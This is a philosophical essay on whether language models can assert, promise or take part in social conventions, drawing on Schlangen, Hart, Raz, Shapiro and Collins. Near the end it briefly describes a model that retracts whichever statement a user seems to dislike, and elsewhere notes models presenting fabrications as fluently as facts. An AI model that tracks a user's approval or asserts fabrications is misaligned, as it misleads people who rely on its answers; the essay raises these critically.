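Schlangen's answer in *Norm Participation Grounds Language* begins with a sentence with a gap: if you see features like these (a picture of a tiger), then you ___ say "there is a tiger". A program that captions photographs works as though the gap were empty. It produces words from a picture, and engineers measure how often the words match a reference caption. Schlangen calls this norm conformance. For a human speaker, he fills the gap with "ought to" and divides the rule into three. Someone who sees those features ought to believe that there is a tiger. Someone who believes there is a tiger ought also to believe that there is a four-legged animal. Someone who believes there is a tiger and wants to tell an English speaker ought to say "there is a tiger".

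People can argue about an "ought". A listener may deny that the rule applies, because the animal is only Schlangen's oversized tabby cat, or may deny that the rule has any authority ("Says who?"). Norm participation consists in handling such disputes by giving and asking for reasons. Schlangen points out that much of ordinary talk involves doing this. In one study he cites, about half of infants' attempts to communicate between the ages of 1 and 1.5 led to some repair of the message. Another, which compared several languages, found an attempt at repair about once every 1.4 minutes. Some disputes reach the courts. In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, although botanists class them as fruit.

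Schlangen rejects the objection that a sufficiently accurate system would have nothing to repair, because accuracy presupposes a single correct set of norms, and no dataset contains the correct answer to what counts as a weed. This is a good reply, but his claim that current systems can only conform to norms dates from 2022. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) say people expect someone who asserts something to defend it against reasonable challenges, explain the grounds for it, avoid contradicting it a moment later and retract it if it proves unsupported. They judge that advanced chatbots already meet these expectations to an impressive degree. Schlangen himself had said that a system able to explain itself and respond to correction would be some way towards meaningful language use. If participation is an ability to exchange reasons in conversation, language models have acquired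 a good deal of it since 2022.

Schlangen remarked in 2022 that organisations must answer for a system's "commitments" because the system cannot suffer the consequences. He made this his main argument in a 2025 lecture, *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?* Someone who makes a false assertion can face anything from a little annoyance to the loss of their freedom, and Schlangen holds that something is a commitment only if breaking it can have consequences. He now bases participation in norms on "mutually recognised personhood". A person is a single individual who can die, whereas a chatbot has an owner, and engineers can back it up and restore it. He concludes that chatbots produce only loose talk.

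Schlangen also shows that the argument can be reversed. If assertion requires personhood and models do assert, then they are persons. Both versions are valid, so the conclusion that models don't assert needs independent grounds for denying that they are persons. His main ground is that people, unlike models, have reasons to care for themselves and can therefore be sanctioned. This is close to Haugeland's requirement that a mind give a damn, though Brandom's scorekeeping account had seemed to involve no such requirement.

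### Why an asserter must be open to sanction

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) give the most careful version of the argument from sanctions. They set two requirements for a system to be able to assert anything. It must produce outputs with descriptive functions, which roughly means that the outputs are supposed to be true or informative. It must also be capable of being sanctioned by those it interacts with.

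A model that has only been pretrained fails the descriptive requirement, because its outputs have at most the function of being probable continuations. Fine-tuning for "groundedness" or "correctness" may give them the function of being true. But a thermometer reading also has that function, and hardly anyone would call it an assertion.

The requirement of sanctions comes from the nature of assertion as a social practice governed by norms, such as the rule that one should assert only what one knows. The philosopher Peter Pagin, whom Williams and Bayne quote, notes that nobody can play chess unless the rules of chess are in force, and the same seems true of assertion. One could say that a norm is in force for speakers who understand it or intend to be bound by it, but whether models can understand or intend anything is already in dispute. Butlin and Viebahn look instead at what other people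 can do to a speaker who breaks the norm. As Williams and Bayne report, they think that people can sanction a speaker only if three conditions hold:

1. The people the speaker deals with keep track of the speaker's credibility.
2. The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and some chatbots may be sensitive to this, since developers train them on human ratings of their answers. But a loss of credibility doesn't harm them. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting inaccurate readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses. People track its accuracy and it responds, but it still seems wrong to say that they are sanctioning it or that it asserts anything, because it has no interests. They do not define interests, but suggest that to have them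 a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something in itself or its surroundings, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots do. Fine-tuned models therefore meet the descriptive requirement at most.

The thermometer example may not show this much. Williams and Bayne point out that a thermometer lacks many things besides interests. It can't defend or explain a reading, or switch between stating, asking and joking. They suspect that if it had these abilities, readers would be less sure that it asserted nothing. I think they are right that the example can't show that a lack of interests, in particular, is what keeps the thermometer from asserting.

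Butlin and Viebahn's third condition also seems stricter than Brandom's account requires. Brandom allowed that a community may punish an offender just by changing what the offender is entitled to do, such as by barring them from a festival. Users who stop repeating what a chatbot tells them similarly withdraw an entitlement from it. Butlin and Viebahn would answer that this is no more a sanction than ceasing to trust a slow clock.

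Williams and Bayne propose that assertion comes in degrees. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day meets only some of the requirements for assertion, and losing credibility is not bad for her in any robust sense. They call both the toddler and chatbots "proto-assertors", without claiming that the two are alike in other ways. Sambrotta rejects the comparison because the toddler partly grasps the norms that adults follow, while a model responds to statistical norms of a different kind. This objection describes training, and leaves open what a trained model does in conversation.

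People can use a model to make assertions or promises. In the philosopher Philip Nickel's example, a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour is responsible for the request she makes. A firm seems to be in the father's position when its software agent sends a supplier the message "we promise to pay on Friday." Williams and Bayne observe that ordinary chats fit the example badly because nobody has written or endorsed the particular reply. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* adds that commitments in speech are always directed at the speaker. If that is right, making the owner responsible still leaves a gap, because the user's complaint, "but you told me," is addressed to the chatbot.

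### Standing as a position

Enzo Fenoglio, a computer scientist, makes a stronger claim in *Asymmetric Communication*. He argues that standing is a position in a practice, which a system cannot have in the way it has a capacity. He says three conditions put language models outside that position. Only the people who receive an output enforce standards of correctness on it, and only people are accountable for what follows. An output also has no practical standing until somebody takes it up, even if only to reject it. Fenoglio thinks these conditions hold however capable models become, and that more persuasive outputs make the conditions easier to forget.

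It follows that no performance could show that a speaker has standing. Fenoglio regards research on whether models can report their own internal states as the most direct challenge to his view. He accepts that some can, to a limited extent and unreliably, but replies that "no behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion". In his view, a reliable report becomes a commitment only within a practice where others can challenge it and the speaker faces consequences if it fails.

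This is right about tests of the machine alone, but standing can be observed by also watching how people treat the machine. Nobody could discover that a man is a magistrate by examining his reasoning or vocabulary, but a visitor to his courtroom could find out by watching how everyone else treats him. Similarly, an observer could watch whether a firm's customers complain to its booking agent, accept the agent's excuses or go straight to the manager.

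Fenoglio calls the three conditions structural rather than empirical. But if people confer standing, then it is an empirical fact that they currently confer none on models, and they could change their minds. Fenoglio says it is an open question whether artificial systems could meet the criterion under future institutional arrangements, and rules out only that a machine could gain standing without others granting it. His argument therefore implies that models will not acquire standing just by improving, but it doesn't show that institutions could never grant it.

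### Participants and instruments

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (December 2025), Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé distinguish participating in norms from being used by others within normative practices. If Alice writes that snow is white, others can ask her to justify the claim. If she gets a model to produce the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" and relies on it, any responsibility for the claim is still hers. Floridi and colleagues conclude that models cannot lie in the way that people do. A ticket machine at a shop counter is also used within a practice without participating in its norms. It prints the number 42, and the customers and the assistant decide whose turn that is.

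According to Floridi and colleagues, Gubelmann replies that training on human feedback has already made models more than instruments in some linguistic practices, so their words have meaning in Wittgenstein's sense of meaning as use. Floridi and colleagues answer that a model cannot treat the training signal as a reason, and that commitments presuppose conscious agency. The appeal to consciousness needs its own argument. Brandom, whom they cite in support, wrote that commitments are "creatures of the practical attitudes" of a community's members, which means that commitments depend on how people treat one another.

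Another problem with the point about reasons is that it would exclude toddlers. A toddler enters the practice by being corrected, but she doesn't weigh reasons when a carer tells her that the animal in the picture is a rhinoceros and not a dinosaur. Sambrotta draws a better distinction. People who correct a child treat her as having committed herself and as answerable for it, whereas someone paid to rank two anonymous replies is hardly holding anyone to account. A user who reproaches a chatbot for going back on its word comes closer, though the user may not mean it.

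Gubelmann's position is limited. The title of his 2024 paper describes speech acts as beyond language models "(For Now)", and Williams and Bayne count him among those who think that models lack the necessary intentions and interests. A model may still be subject to norms for using the word "promise" correctly, even if it cannot make a promise. If so, Gubelmann and his critics disagree about whether correct use is already a kind of participation, but agree that a model cannot yet take on an obligation by promising.

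### When an imitated move is a move

In 1980 John Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm does not get anyone wet. Critics of language models often apply the same point to speech. Sambrotta, for example, calls model outputs "degenerate speech acts", which simulate the structure of assertion without the commitments that give it force.

Games differ from storms, however, because rain wets people whatever they think of it, while a chess move is a move because of its place in a game that the players recognise. If a program that imitates grandmasters' moves prints "bishop to c4", and its opponent moves the piece and replies, the program has made a real move. The same holds for the conventions that Lewis described. If a software agent joins a booking queue and the others line up behind it, it has a place in the queue.

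An auction bid requires more than recognition by the other participants. A buyer may set a program to bid up to £50 for a lamp, and each bid it enters raises the price like any other. If the program wins, the buyer owes the money. The bids are genuine, but they are the buyer's, and without someone to pay, the auctioneer would have nothing to accept. An auctioneer can also mistake a cough for a bid, but will reopen the bidding once the mistake comes to light, so treating something as a bid for a moment isn't enough to make it one.

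Sometimes the other participants only pretend to grant this standing. Two actors who exchange vows on stage are not married, even if the rest of the cast throws confetti. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, thinks that conversations with chatbots are like this. He treats a chatbot's outputs as props in a game of make-believe, much as a banana can serve as Brutus's dagger, an idea he takes from the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of fiction. On his view, the outputs have no literal meaning but are meaningful within the game. A secretary once asked Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, to leave the room while she talked to it. Mallory thinks she was probably imagining a listener and was not deluded about the program. People can still learn facts through this kind of pretence, as they do from a map when they imagine Italy as a boot.

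The secretary may well be engaging in make-believe. That explanation is less convincing for someone who books a train because a chatbot told her it leaves at nine. She plans her day around the answer and would be angry to miss the train. Williams and Bayne also object that, on Mallory's account, the only important difference between a chatbot and a calculator is that the chatbot is a better prop.

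How far simulation falls short therefore depends on the act. A chess move requires players who accept it as a move in their game, and a bid requires someone who will pay. A promise requires someone who will still be bound by it when it is due, and the person who accepts it must be able to hold the promiser to it. A model's words can count as a promise if a firm stands behind them, but then the firm has made the promise. The chess example cannot show whether the model itself could ever make one, because a game of chess need not leave anyone with an obligation.

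### Whether the view denies understanding or only membership

Those who deny standing to models differ over what else they deny. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models lack the intentions that literal meaning requires. This claim is about the words themselves and would hold even if everybody treated models as participants. Butlin and Viebahn confine their conclusion to assertion. In a lecture, Schlangen sets aside "meaning" and "understanding" as unclear notions and asks only what a machine's utterances achieve as speech acts. Fenoglio, by contrast, regards understanding itself as a status that people confer within a practice, so a model without standing has no understanding by definition.

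Human cases suggest that understanding a convention doesn't require the standing to take part in it. In many legal systems, a sixteen-year-old cannot bind herself by most contracts, although she may understand a contract better than her parents do. A defender of the requirement will say that she acquired her understanding through other practices in which she is a full participant, and that a total outsider would be different. That may be true, but then her understanding of contracts doesn't depend on her standing to make them, and the general argument has to rest on how understanding is acquired.

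Some evidence suggests that models can grasp the norms of assertion whether or not they can assert. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) concerns Moore's paradox, the oddity of sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe it", which could be true but which nobody can properly assert. The researchers worked out what a speaker called Robin may say in twelve situations, according to each model, and compared the results with four candidate speakers. The first may say anything true. The second may say whatever suits her act when she is reading aloud, teasing or misspeaking. The other two also follow a norm for real assertions. One may assert only what the evidence justifies, and the other only what she believes.

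The speakers implied by the models' answers did more than follow literal truth. In one situation, only the evidence norm permits the paradoxical sentence, and almost every speaker derived from the Qwen, Gemma and Haiku models ruled the sentence out. This fits a belief norm better than an evidence norm, though the models did not all agree. It is also knowledge about Robin, which a model could have without being held to the norm itself. But such results are a problem for the claim that models understand nothing about the practice, and Fenoglio can set them aside only by continuing to treat understanding as a matter of status.

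### Whether withholding standing is circular

One possible reason for not treating a model as answerable is that it has no standing. But on this view it has no standing because nobody treats it as answerable, so the reasoning is circular. This is not a problem if the aim is only to describe how standing works. Money works in the same way, since people accept banknotes because they are money, and banknotes are money because people accept them. But the circular reasoning can't justify denying a model standing. English law once denied married women the power to make most contracts in their own names, and their lack of that power was no reason to go on denying it.

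A defender therefore needs a reason for granting or withholding standing that doesn't itself appeal to standing. Butlin and Viebahn point to interests, and Schlangen points to the vulnerability of having a single life that nobody can restore from a backup. Both are features of the system, so evidence about the system becomes relevant again. Fenoglio is right that such evidence cannot show that a model has standing, but it can bear on whether people ought to grant it.

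Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suspect that such requirements describe human speakers rather than speakers in general. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), they predict that existing theories of assertion and commitment will prove too human-centred, and that philosophers will find more abstract versions that fit machines. Williams and Bayne reply that nobody has yet produced such a theory or shown that it would be better than existing ones. Even without one, the prediction gives some reason to question whether consciousness or a perishable body is obviously necessary.

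The way adults treat children suggests another way out of the circle. Adults hold children to promises before the children fully understand what a promise is, and the children grow into the standing they have been given. People could try the same with models. Schlangen considers the proposal that a named model could "suffer" when users abandon it or its developer retrains it, and finds that this gives only a semblance of accountability, spread over all the model's conversations. A user who received a bad answer still has not held anyone to that answer.

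His best reason against granting standing is the effect on people who would rely on it. When a person asserts something, a hearer may repeat it and refer any challenge back to the speaker. If a chatbot's output only looks like an assertion, nobody else is responsible for it, and hearers who repeat it find that they must answer for it themselves. This reason isn't circular, and it doesn't depend on what goes on inside the model. It would be much weaker if some institution ensured that a challenge always reached someone, or something, that had to answer it.

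## The view that rules can be understood without being accepted

A lawyer in Lisbon who thinks Brazilian tax law is unjust can still tell a client what he owes under it. She has nothing at stake in that law and nobody will hold her to it, but it would be strange to deny that she understands it. Her understanding is detached, meaning she grasps and applies the law from the viewpoint of people who accept it, without accepting it herself.

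H. L. A. Hart made acceptance, or treating a rule as a standard, central to *The Concept of Law* (1961). He wanted to explain what separates people who live by a rule from people who merely take it into account. His answer includes neither the anticipation of sanctions nor felt pressure, the two halves of premise 2.

### Threats and obligations

Hart attacked a tradition that explained law in terms of punishment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law* (2001), the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin and other early theorists held that a community's laws are the commands of a sovereign who can credibly threaten those who disobey. For Austin, having a duty means being likely to suffer for failing to fulfill it.

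In "Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules", the fifth chapter of his book, Hart tests this theory on a robbery. A gunman orders a man to hand over his money or be shot. We would say that the man "was obliged" to hand it over, but not that he "had an obligation" to. The first remark is mostly about his beliefs and motives. He expected serious harm and handed over the money to avoid it. An obligation doesn't depend on beliefs or motives. Someone has a duty to report for military service even if he is sure that nobody will catch him, and whether or not he reports.

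Austin's theory refers to the real chance of punishment and not to anyone's fears, so Hart makes a further objection to it. He argues that it is no contradiction to say that a man had a duty to report but ran no risk of punishment because he had fled the country or bribed the police. Hart grants that duty and risk usually go together, and that there would be little point in talking about people's obligations if nobody ever enforced them.

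The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, in *The Path of the Law* (1897), recommended looking at the law as a "bad man" does, who cares only about the material consequences that knowledge of the law lets him predict. Suppose such a man can save £10 in garage fees by parking in a restricted bay, where the fine is £60. If $p$ is his chance of getting a ticket, parking there costs him $60p$ on average, so he does it whenever

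$$60p<10,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p<\tfrac{1}{6}.$$

When the only traffic warden goes on holiday, $p$ drops to zero and he parks there every day. He has everything he needs to make his decision. But he is still breaking the rule even though he no longer risks a fine, so his duty not to park there can't consist in that risk.

Hart's main objection is that the bad man's forecast leaves out why the warden writes tickets. She is reacting to his parking, not predicting a hostile reaction to it, and she takes the breach as her reason. Hart thinks any society contains some bad men, but he objects that a theory built around them leaves out everyone else, including the person who is willing to do what the law requires if someone tells her what it is.

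### Habits, rules and feelings

Hart distinguishes accepting a rule from having a habit, as well as from just avoiding penalties. In *Sovereign and Subject*, the preceding chapter, he compares a group that goes to the cinema on Saturday nights with a group whose men bare their heads in church. Both behave regularly, but nobody need criticise a man who skips the cinema, whereas a man who keeps his hat on in church can expect criticism, and most people there, often including him, will think it justified. The churchgoers also regard baring the head as a standard for the whole group, while the filmgoers need have no view about what the others do and may not even know that the others go. Hart calls the churchgoers' attitude to their standard the internal point of view.

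The difference affects what people can conclude about new cases. Hart imagines a country whose people have long habitually obeyed a king called Rex. Rex dies, and his son issues his first order. The old habit doesn't give anyone a right to succeed Rex or make it likely that people will obey his son. But if they accept a rule that the eldest son succeeds, the order is law as soon as he gives it. An observer who knows about the rule can then expect them to obey, while one who has recorded only the habit can't predict whether they will.

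Critics have doubted that rules and practices match as closely as Hart supposed. *The Concept of Law* treats having a rule as engaging in a certain kind of practice. But *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law* notes that people generally stand back from the kerb before crossing a busy road, and have good reason to, though there is no rule that they must. Conversely, people may have duties to future generations that no existing practice reflects. These are serious problems for a theory of every kind of duty, but they matter less for conventions, which don't exist without a practice.

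For Hart, accepting a rule requires a critical attitude, which people show when they criticise others and themselves, demand conformity, and admit that such demands are fair when others make them. It does not require feeling bound, and Hart holds that such feelings are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a binding rule. A driver can stop at a red light while thinking about dinner and still accept the rule. A swindler who left without paying his rent had an obligation to pay it, even if he felt no pressure to.

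People can accept a system of rules without morally approving of it. Hart allows that they may do so out of long-term self-interest, concern for others, unthinking tradition or just a wish to do as others do. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), adds that judges might apply the law only to collect their pay.

Sanctions and feelings still matter in Hart's theory, as facts about the group. He thinks people speak of "obligations", and not just of what someone ought to do, when serious social pressure supports a rule. The pressure may be only disapproval, and it may rely heavily on shame and guilt. Rules of etiquette usually have too little pressure behind them to impose obligations. A society whose members never reproached anyone might therefore have few or no obligations in Hart's sense. But premise 2 is about each participant. On Hart's account,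 someone who keeps to the queue and objects when others don't is a full participant, even if they never feel embarrassed or guilty and even when nobody is watching.

### Four points of view

Hart described everyone who doesn't accept a rule as taking an "external" point of view, which groups very different people together. One criticism, made in an essay from the Mises Institute, is that someone who watches the traffic lights from the pavement isn't driving, and so never has to decide whether to stop. A driver who stops only for fear of a fine does have to decide. To address this, Shapiro separates people who must choose how to respond to a rule from people who only want to describe it, and then divides each group in two.

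| Point of view | Interest in the rule | At the shop counter |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting participant | follows it and criticises breaches | waits, and objects when someone pushes in |
| Non-accepting participant (the bad man) | avoids the penalties | waits while the others might react |
| Observer of attitudes | describes how participants regard it | reports that customers think newcomers ought to go to the back |
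| Observer of behaviour only | correlates actions with reactions | reports that stares tend to follow when someone walks to the front |

Hart's "internal point of view" belongs only to the participant who accepts the rules. The bad man does not take it, although he is an insider too. Hart's example of an observer of behaviour is someone who has watched a traffic signal for a while and says that cars will probably stop when it turns red, much as clouds are a sign of rain. He may predict very well, but he misses that the drivers treat the light as a reason to stop.

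Pretraining rewards a language model only for good predictions, but the model has more evidence than this last kind of observer, who in Hart's example has only moving cars to go on. Its training text contains drivers explaining why they stopped, pedestrians shouting at the ones who didn't, and magistrates giving reasons for fines. To predict such text well, the model has to learn what people count as a breach, an excuse or a fair complaint, which is the information that an observer of attitudes collects. Asked about the queue, a current model will explain where newcomers ought to stand and why others would be annoyed, rather than report a correlation between movements and stares. A critic who infers from the way the model learned that it treats all these words as mere signs, as Hart's observer treats the light, commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy.

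When developers run a model as an agent, it has to act on conventions as well as describe them. For example, it must either join a booking queue or bypass it. Holmes's "bad man" is a poor comparison for such a model. He avoids fines because he wants to keep his money, and a model without interests would have no such motive to obey or to cheat.

Whether a model could be an accepting participant depends on how much acceptance involves. Shapiro interprets it as a commitment to conform to the rule, to criticise others who don't, not to criticise people who make such criticisms, and to use words such as "ought" and "wrong" in making them. Hart called it a "standing disposition", and Shapiro adds that people can acquire it for any reason. If so, training could probably instil it. A model would show the outward signs of acceptance if it waited its turn, objected when another agent pushed in, and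 conceded the point when caught doing the same. There are still two good objections. Shapiro's commitment includes an intention to conform, and whether models have intentions is in dispute. Also, a disposition hardly counts as standing if one line of new instructions can reverse it.

Acceptance also has parts that can occur separately. Baurmann (2009), in *The Internal Point of View as a Rational Choice?*, separates understanding a rule from preferring to follow it, as Bicchieri does, but also distinguishes preferring to follow it oneself from preferring that others follow it. For example, a customer may sincerely want everyone else to queue while hoping to skip the queue herself. For Baurmann, understanding a rule means knowing how a statement about what people ought to do differs from a statement of fact, and being able to interpret the rule and recognise the situations it covers.

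### Advice from people who do not accept the rule

Hart regarded himself as an observer of attitudes. The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that no outside observer could adequately describe how participants see the law. Hart answered in the *Postscript* to the second edition of his book (1994) that a theorist must understand what it is to take the internal point of view, and in that limited sense must be able to put himself in an insider's place, but doesn't have to accept the law to do so.

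The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an adviser who tells people what to do under a set of rules needs no more commitment to those rules than a theorist does. *Detached Statements* (McBride, 2017) examines his example of an Orthodox Jew who knows little about Rabbinical law and asks a Catholic friend, who is an expert in it, what he should do. The friend answers, "You ought to do such and such." Both men know that this is not the friend's own opinion of what the other man really ought to do. Raz calls the answer a detached statement, though a rabbi could use the same words to make a committed one. A meat-eater also makes a detached statement when he tells a vegetarian at a dinner party that she shouldn't eat a dish because it contains meat, as does a lawyer who tells a client to pay £80 in income tax.

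Carpentier explains in *Legal Statements* (2023) that an adviser like the Catholic adopts the viewpoint of someone who considers the norm binding, without sharing it, so that the hearer can use the statement in deciding what to do. The Catholic is not reporting a fact about Orthodox Jews. Hart once suggested comparing such statements to translation. In his example, a German officer orders British prisoners to stand, and an interpreter says "Stand up!" The interpreter uses the words of a command, but the order is the officer's. Eugenio Bulygin, another legal philosopher, objected that a translation is not meant to describe the original.

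McBride tries to show exactly what the Catholic has told his friend. Let $I$ mean that the friend intends to keep Orthodox law, let $\varphi$ mean that he performs the act in question, and let $O$ mean "it ought to be that". There are two ways to read the advice as a conditional:

$$I\rightarrow O(\varphi)\qquad\text{or}\qquad O(I\rightarrow\varphi).$$

The formula on the left implies that anyone with the intention ought to perform the act, so people could create obligations merely by intending things. The one on the right only forbids the friend from having the intention without acting on it, so he can satisfy it by performing the act or by giving up the intention. McBride compares the friend to a man who intends to be a serial killer. It doesn't follow that the man ought to murder several people, because he can also meet the requirement by dropping his plan, as the rule against murder requires.

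Raz thought that the adviser speaks on the assumption that the norm is valid, and that detached statements are not conditional. Shapiro later treated such statements as descriptions of the legal point of view with no normative force of their own. Luís Duarte d'Almeida, whom McBride quotes, thinks they are "either pointless or uninformative". One can see why in the vegetarian's case, since she already knows that she shouldn't eat meat and learns only what is in the dish. These disagreements concern the logic of the adviser's sentence, and give no reason to doubt that the Catholic knows the answer to his friend's question.

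Raz and Hart also disagreed about what kind of acceptance the Catholic withholds. For Raz, a committed statement expresses *moral* acceptance of a norm. He thought that someone who accepts a norm only for personal reasons, such as self-interest, accepts it weakly and is insincere when she says what others ought to do. Hart replied that judges share a settled practice of applying the laws that certain sources identify, and can sincerely take part in it without endorsing it morally. Kevin Toh defends Hart's account of acceptance against Raz in *Raz on Detachment, Acceptance and Describability* (2007). Hart's view is much easier to believe, at least for conventions, because someone can accept that the queue starts on the left without any moral conviction.

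Much of what language models tell people about rules resembles the Catholic's advice. Someone who asks which fork to use at a formal dinner wants to know what to do, and doesn't care whether the adviser respects the custom. But the Catholic and his friend both know that the Catholic doesn't accept the rules he is explaining, whereas a user who reads "You must apologise to her" may well take it as the model's own verdict, since the wording doesn't indicate otherwise. The comparison is also misleading if the model has no commitments of its own, because the Catholic could accept the rules he explains, and such a model might be unable to accept any.

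### Whether everyone could be detached

Shapiro ends his essay with a claim that seems to contradict Raz. He writes that it is "nonsensical" to think or say that the law imposes obligations unless one also accepts the rules that impose them. If this applied to every speaker, both the Catholic and the lawyer in Lisbon would be talking nonsense.

The argument behind the claim is about people who live under a system such as Austin's and obey it from habit or fear. Neither motive would give them the idea that their sovereign had a right to rule. People don't treat their habits as standards. As Shapiro says, hardly anyone tells himself that he should have said "um" more often today. And someone who obeys only from fear regards himself as free to disobey whenever he can get away with it. Yet real participants do think of themselves and others as having obligations. Austin's theory therefore gets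 their motives wrong and makes their thoughts unintelligible.

This shows what people must accept if they are to see *themselves* as obligated. It doesn't show that someone who speaks on their behalf, from their point of view, must accept the same things. Shapiro himself allows that an observer can truly say that people around here have a rule about taking off hats in church. In a passage that McBride quotes from his later book *Legality* (2011), Shapiro also reports Hart's view that the bad man can describe the law in normative terms. What the bad man says is true if judges accept the rule of recognition, the basic rule that determines what counts as law in their system, whether or not he accepts it. Shapiro's claim is therefore best understood as one about the practice as a whole, that talk of obligation makes sense only if some people accept the rules.

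How many people must accept the rules depends on the group. Hart thinks that in a small society with no officials, only a minority can reject the rules, because otherwise those who reject them would have too little social pressure to fear. In a developed legal system, it may be enough for the officials to accept the rule of recognition, so a system with machine officials would raise a further question. Baurmann requires acceptance only by a "sufficiently large subset" of the group, whose size varies with circumstances.

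A person can describe the rules of a queue without accepting them only if someone else accepts them. If no customer cared about queues, none of them could explain what people who care about queues think one ought to do, because there would be no such people. A model can still give advice about human conventions, since plenty of humans accept them. But this dependence would be a problem for a population made up entirely of models that described conventions without accepting them.

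### Fluency learned through talk alone

Raz's advisers are counterexamples to the claim that understanding a rule requires accepting it. But premise 1 requires only that one be *able* to take part in the practice, and the advisers could accept the rules they explain. The Catholic might convert, and the meat-eater might give up meat. To challenge premise 1, one needs examples of people who understand a practice they can't take part in.

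Harry Collins, a sociologist of science at Cardiff University, has spent much of his career studying such cases, and is one himself. Since the 1970s he has studied the physicists who search for gravitational waves, and he learned to discuss their work fluently although he could not have done it. Collins and his colleague Robert Evans call this interactional expertise, a command of the language of a practice without the ability to carry it out. They contrast it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the work.

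Collins tests for interactional expertise with an imitation game adapted from Alan Turing's. A judge who belongs to some group puts written questions to two people he cannot see. One belongs to the group and answers naturally, while the other pretends to belong. The judge then says which is which and how sure he is. In an early version, a gravitational-wave physicist set technical questions, and a second physicist in the field and Collins each answered them. Of nine specialists who compared the answers, seven could not tell which were the physicist's, and two took Collins for the physicist.

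Collins and Evans later scored such games with an identification ratio:

$$\text{IR}=\frac{\text{right guesses}-\text{wrong guesses}}{\text{all judgements, including "don't know"}}.$$

The score is 1 if the judges always spot the pretender, and close to 0 if they are guessing. The gravitational-wave trial would score $(0-2)/9$, about $-0.22$. The minus sign means very little with so few judges, and the more important result is that none of the specialists identified Collins.

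One clever sociologist might just be good at bluffing. The experiments with colour-blind people that Collins, Evans and colleagues published in 2006 are more informative because they ran the game in both directions. Colour-blind people pretended to have normal colour vision in front of judges who had it, and people with normal colour vision pretended to be colour-blind in front of colour-blind judges. Collins expected the colour-blind pretenders to do better, because they have spent their lives among people who talk about colours, while most other people have rarely heard colour-blind people discuss what they see. As he expected, judges could not reliably pick out the colour-blind pretenders but were much better at catching the people who pretended to be colour-blind. People without perfect pitch also did badly when they pretended to have it, since few of them had spent much time among people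 who do. Immersion in other people's talk explains these results better than a general talent for deception.

Collins drew on such cases in a long argument with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held that understanding depends on having a human body. Collins agreed that a community's language reflects its members' bodies and what they do with them, but he thought an individual could learn that language from the others with very little of the usual body or practice. Hart's account implies much the same about acceptance, which a group needs even though some of its members don't.

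The experiments come closer to refuting premise 1 than Raz's examples do, but being colour-blind is different from being outside a convention. A colour-blind person lacks a kind of sensation, but he has still stood in queues, made promises and been embarrassed, so he lacks nothing that taking part in social rules could have given him. The experiments also relied on written conversation, which tests only whether someone can talk correctly, and perhaps whether he can predict. It can't show whether Collins could have told from a frown in the laboratory that he had broken an unwritten rule.

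Collins doesn't extend the result to language models. In a 2024 article on artificial intelligence and the sociology of knowledge, he acknowledged their startling progress with language but denied that learning from the internet amounts to socialisation. Children acquire their moral bearings by growing up among other people. Models have had no such upbringing, and he thinks this is why they present fabrications as fluently as facts. Developers try to socialise them afterwards by training them to fit accepted ethics. Collins left open the possibility that future systems might acquire an equivalent of early socialisation if they could understand speech and recognise objects well enough.

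He had already distinguished immersion in a community's talk from reading alone. An outsider who learned about gravitational waves only from the journals would take seriously some papers that specialists ignore, because specialists share their opinions of those papers mainly in conversation. This is a good reason for caution about anything that learns from text. But models learn from written arguments, gossip and complaints as well as from journals, and it is unclear how much of what people pick up in conversation is missing from those texts. The fabrications are weaker evidence, since people who lie habitually have usually had ordinary upbringings.

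### What a detached speaker still accepts

Everyone used as an example of detached understanding accepts many other rules. The Catholic has a religion of his own, the lawyer in Lisbon accepts the duties of her profession, and Collins's colour-blind volunteers presumably keep their promises. Perhaps the Catholic knows what "ought" means to an Orthodox Jew only because he has obligations himself and can imagine having different ones. Hart's remark about putting oneself in an insider's place strengthens this objection, because someone who had never been an insider in any practice might have no idea what to imagine.

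If the objection is about how people learn, these examples can't settle it, because everyone in them grew up accepting some rules, as did the wedding interpreter and the sixteen-year-old who understands contracts. The objection is stronger as a claim about what giving detached advice involves. McBride argues that detached statements get their force from norms of rationality, which require a person's intentions to be consistent. The Catholic's advice is useful because his friend would be inconsistent if he intended to keep the law but didn't intend to do what it requires. An adviser who saw nothing wrong with inconsistency could hardly explain why the advice mattered. A detached adviser must also treat a misreading of the law as a mistake to correct, which is close to what Winch required of anyone who follows a rule. She therefore has to accept some standards of reasoning, whatever she thinks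 of the law.

This concession doesn't restore premise 1. That premise says that understanding a convention requires being able to take part in *that* convention, and standards of reasoning are separate from the convention being explained. An adviser who must be consistent to explain a queue need not be able to queue. Accepting these standards, in Hart's sense, also doesn't require sanctions or felt pressure. It is unclear whether the standards have real authority. McBride cites Niko Kolodny, who thinks that rationality only appears to be normative, and John Broome, who finds it plausible that rationality really is normative but admits that he can't find an argument for this.

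A language model would still have to meet the weaker condition. Suppose it tells the Orthodox Jew that he may eat a certain dish, then quotes a rule that forbids it. If it detects the conflict, identifies which statement was wrong and withdraws it, it handles the contradiction much as a careful adviser would. If it withdraws whichever statement he seems to dislike, it is tracking his approval, and the Catholic would be a better adviser.

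## The view that conventions need no sense of obligation

A detached adviser relies on other people to accept the rule she explains. On David Lewis's account, a convention might not need anyone to accept a rule. Guala's *The Normativity of Lewis Conventions* gives the example of Italian drivers, who keep to the right because they don't want to crash. Hardly any do it for fear of the police, and each would move to the left if everyone else did, whatever the law said.

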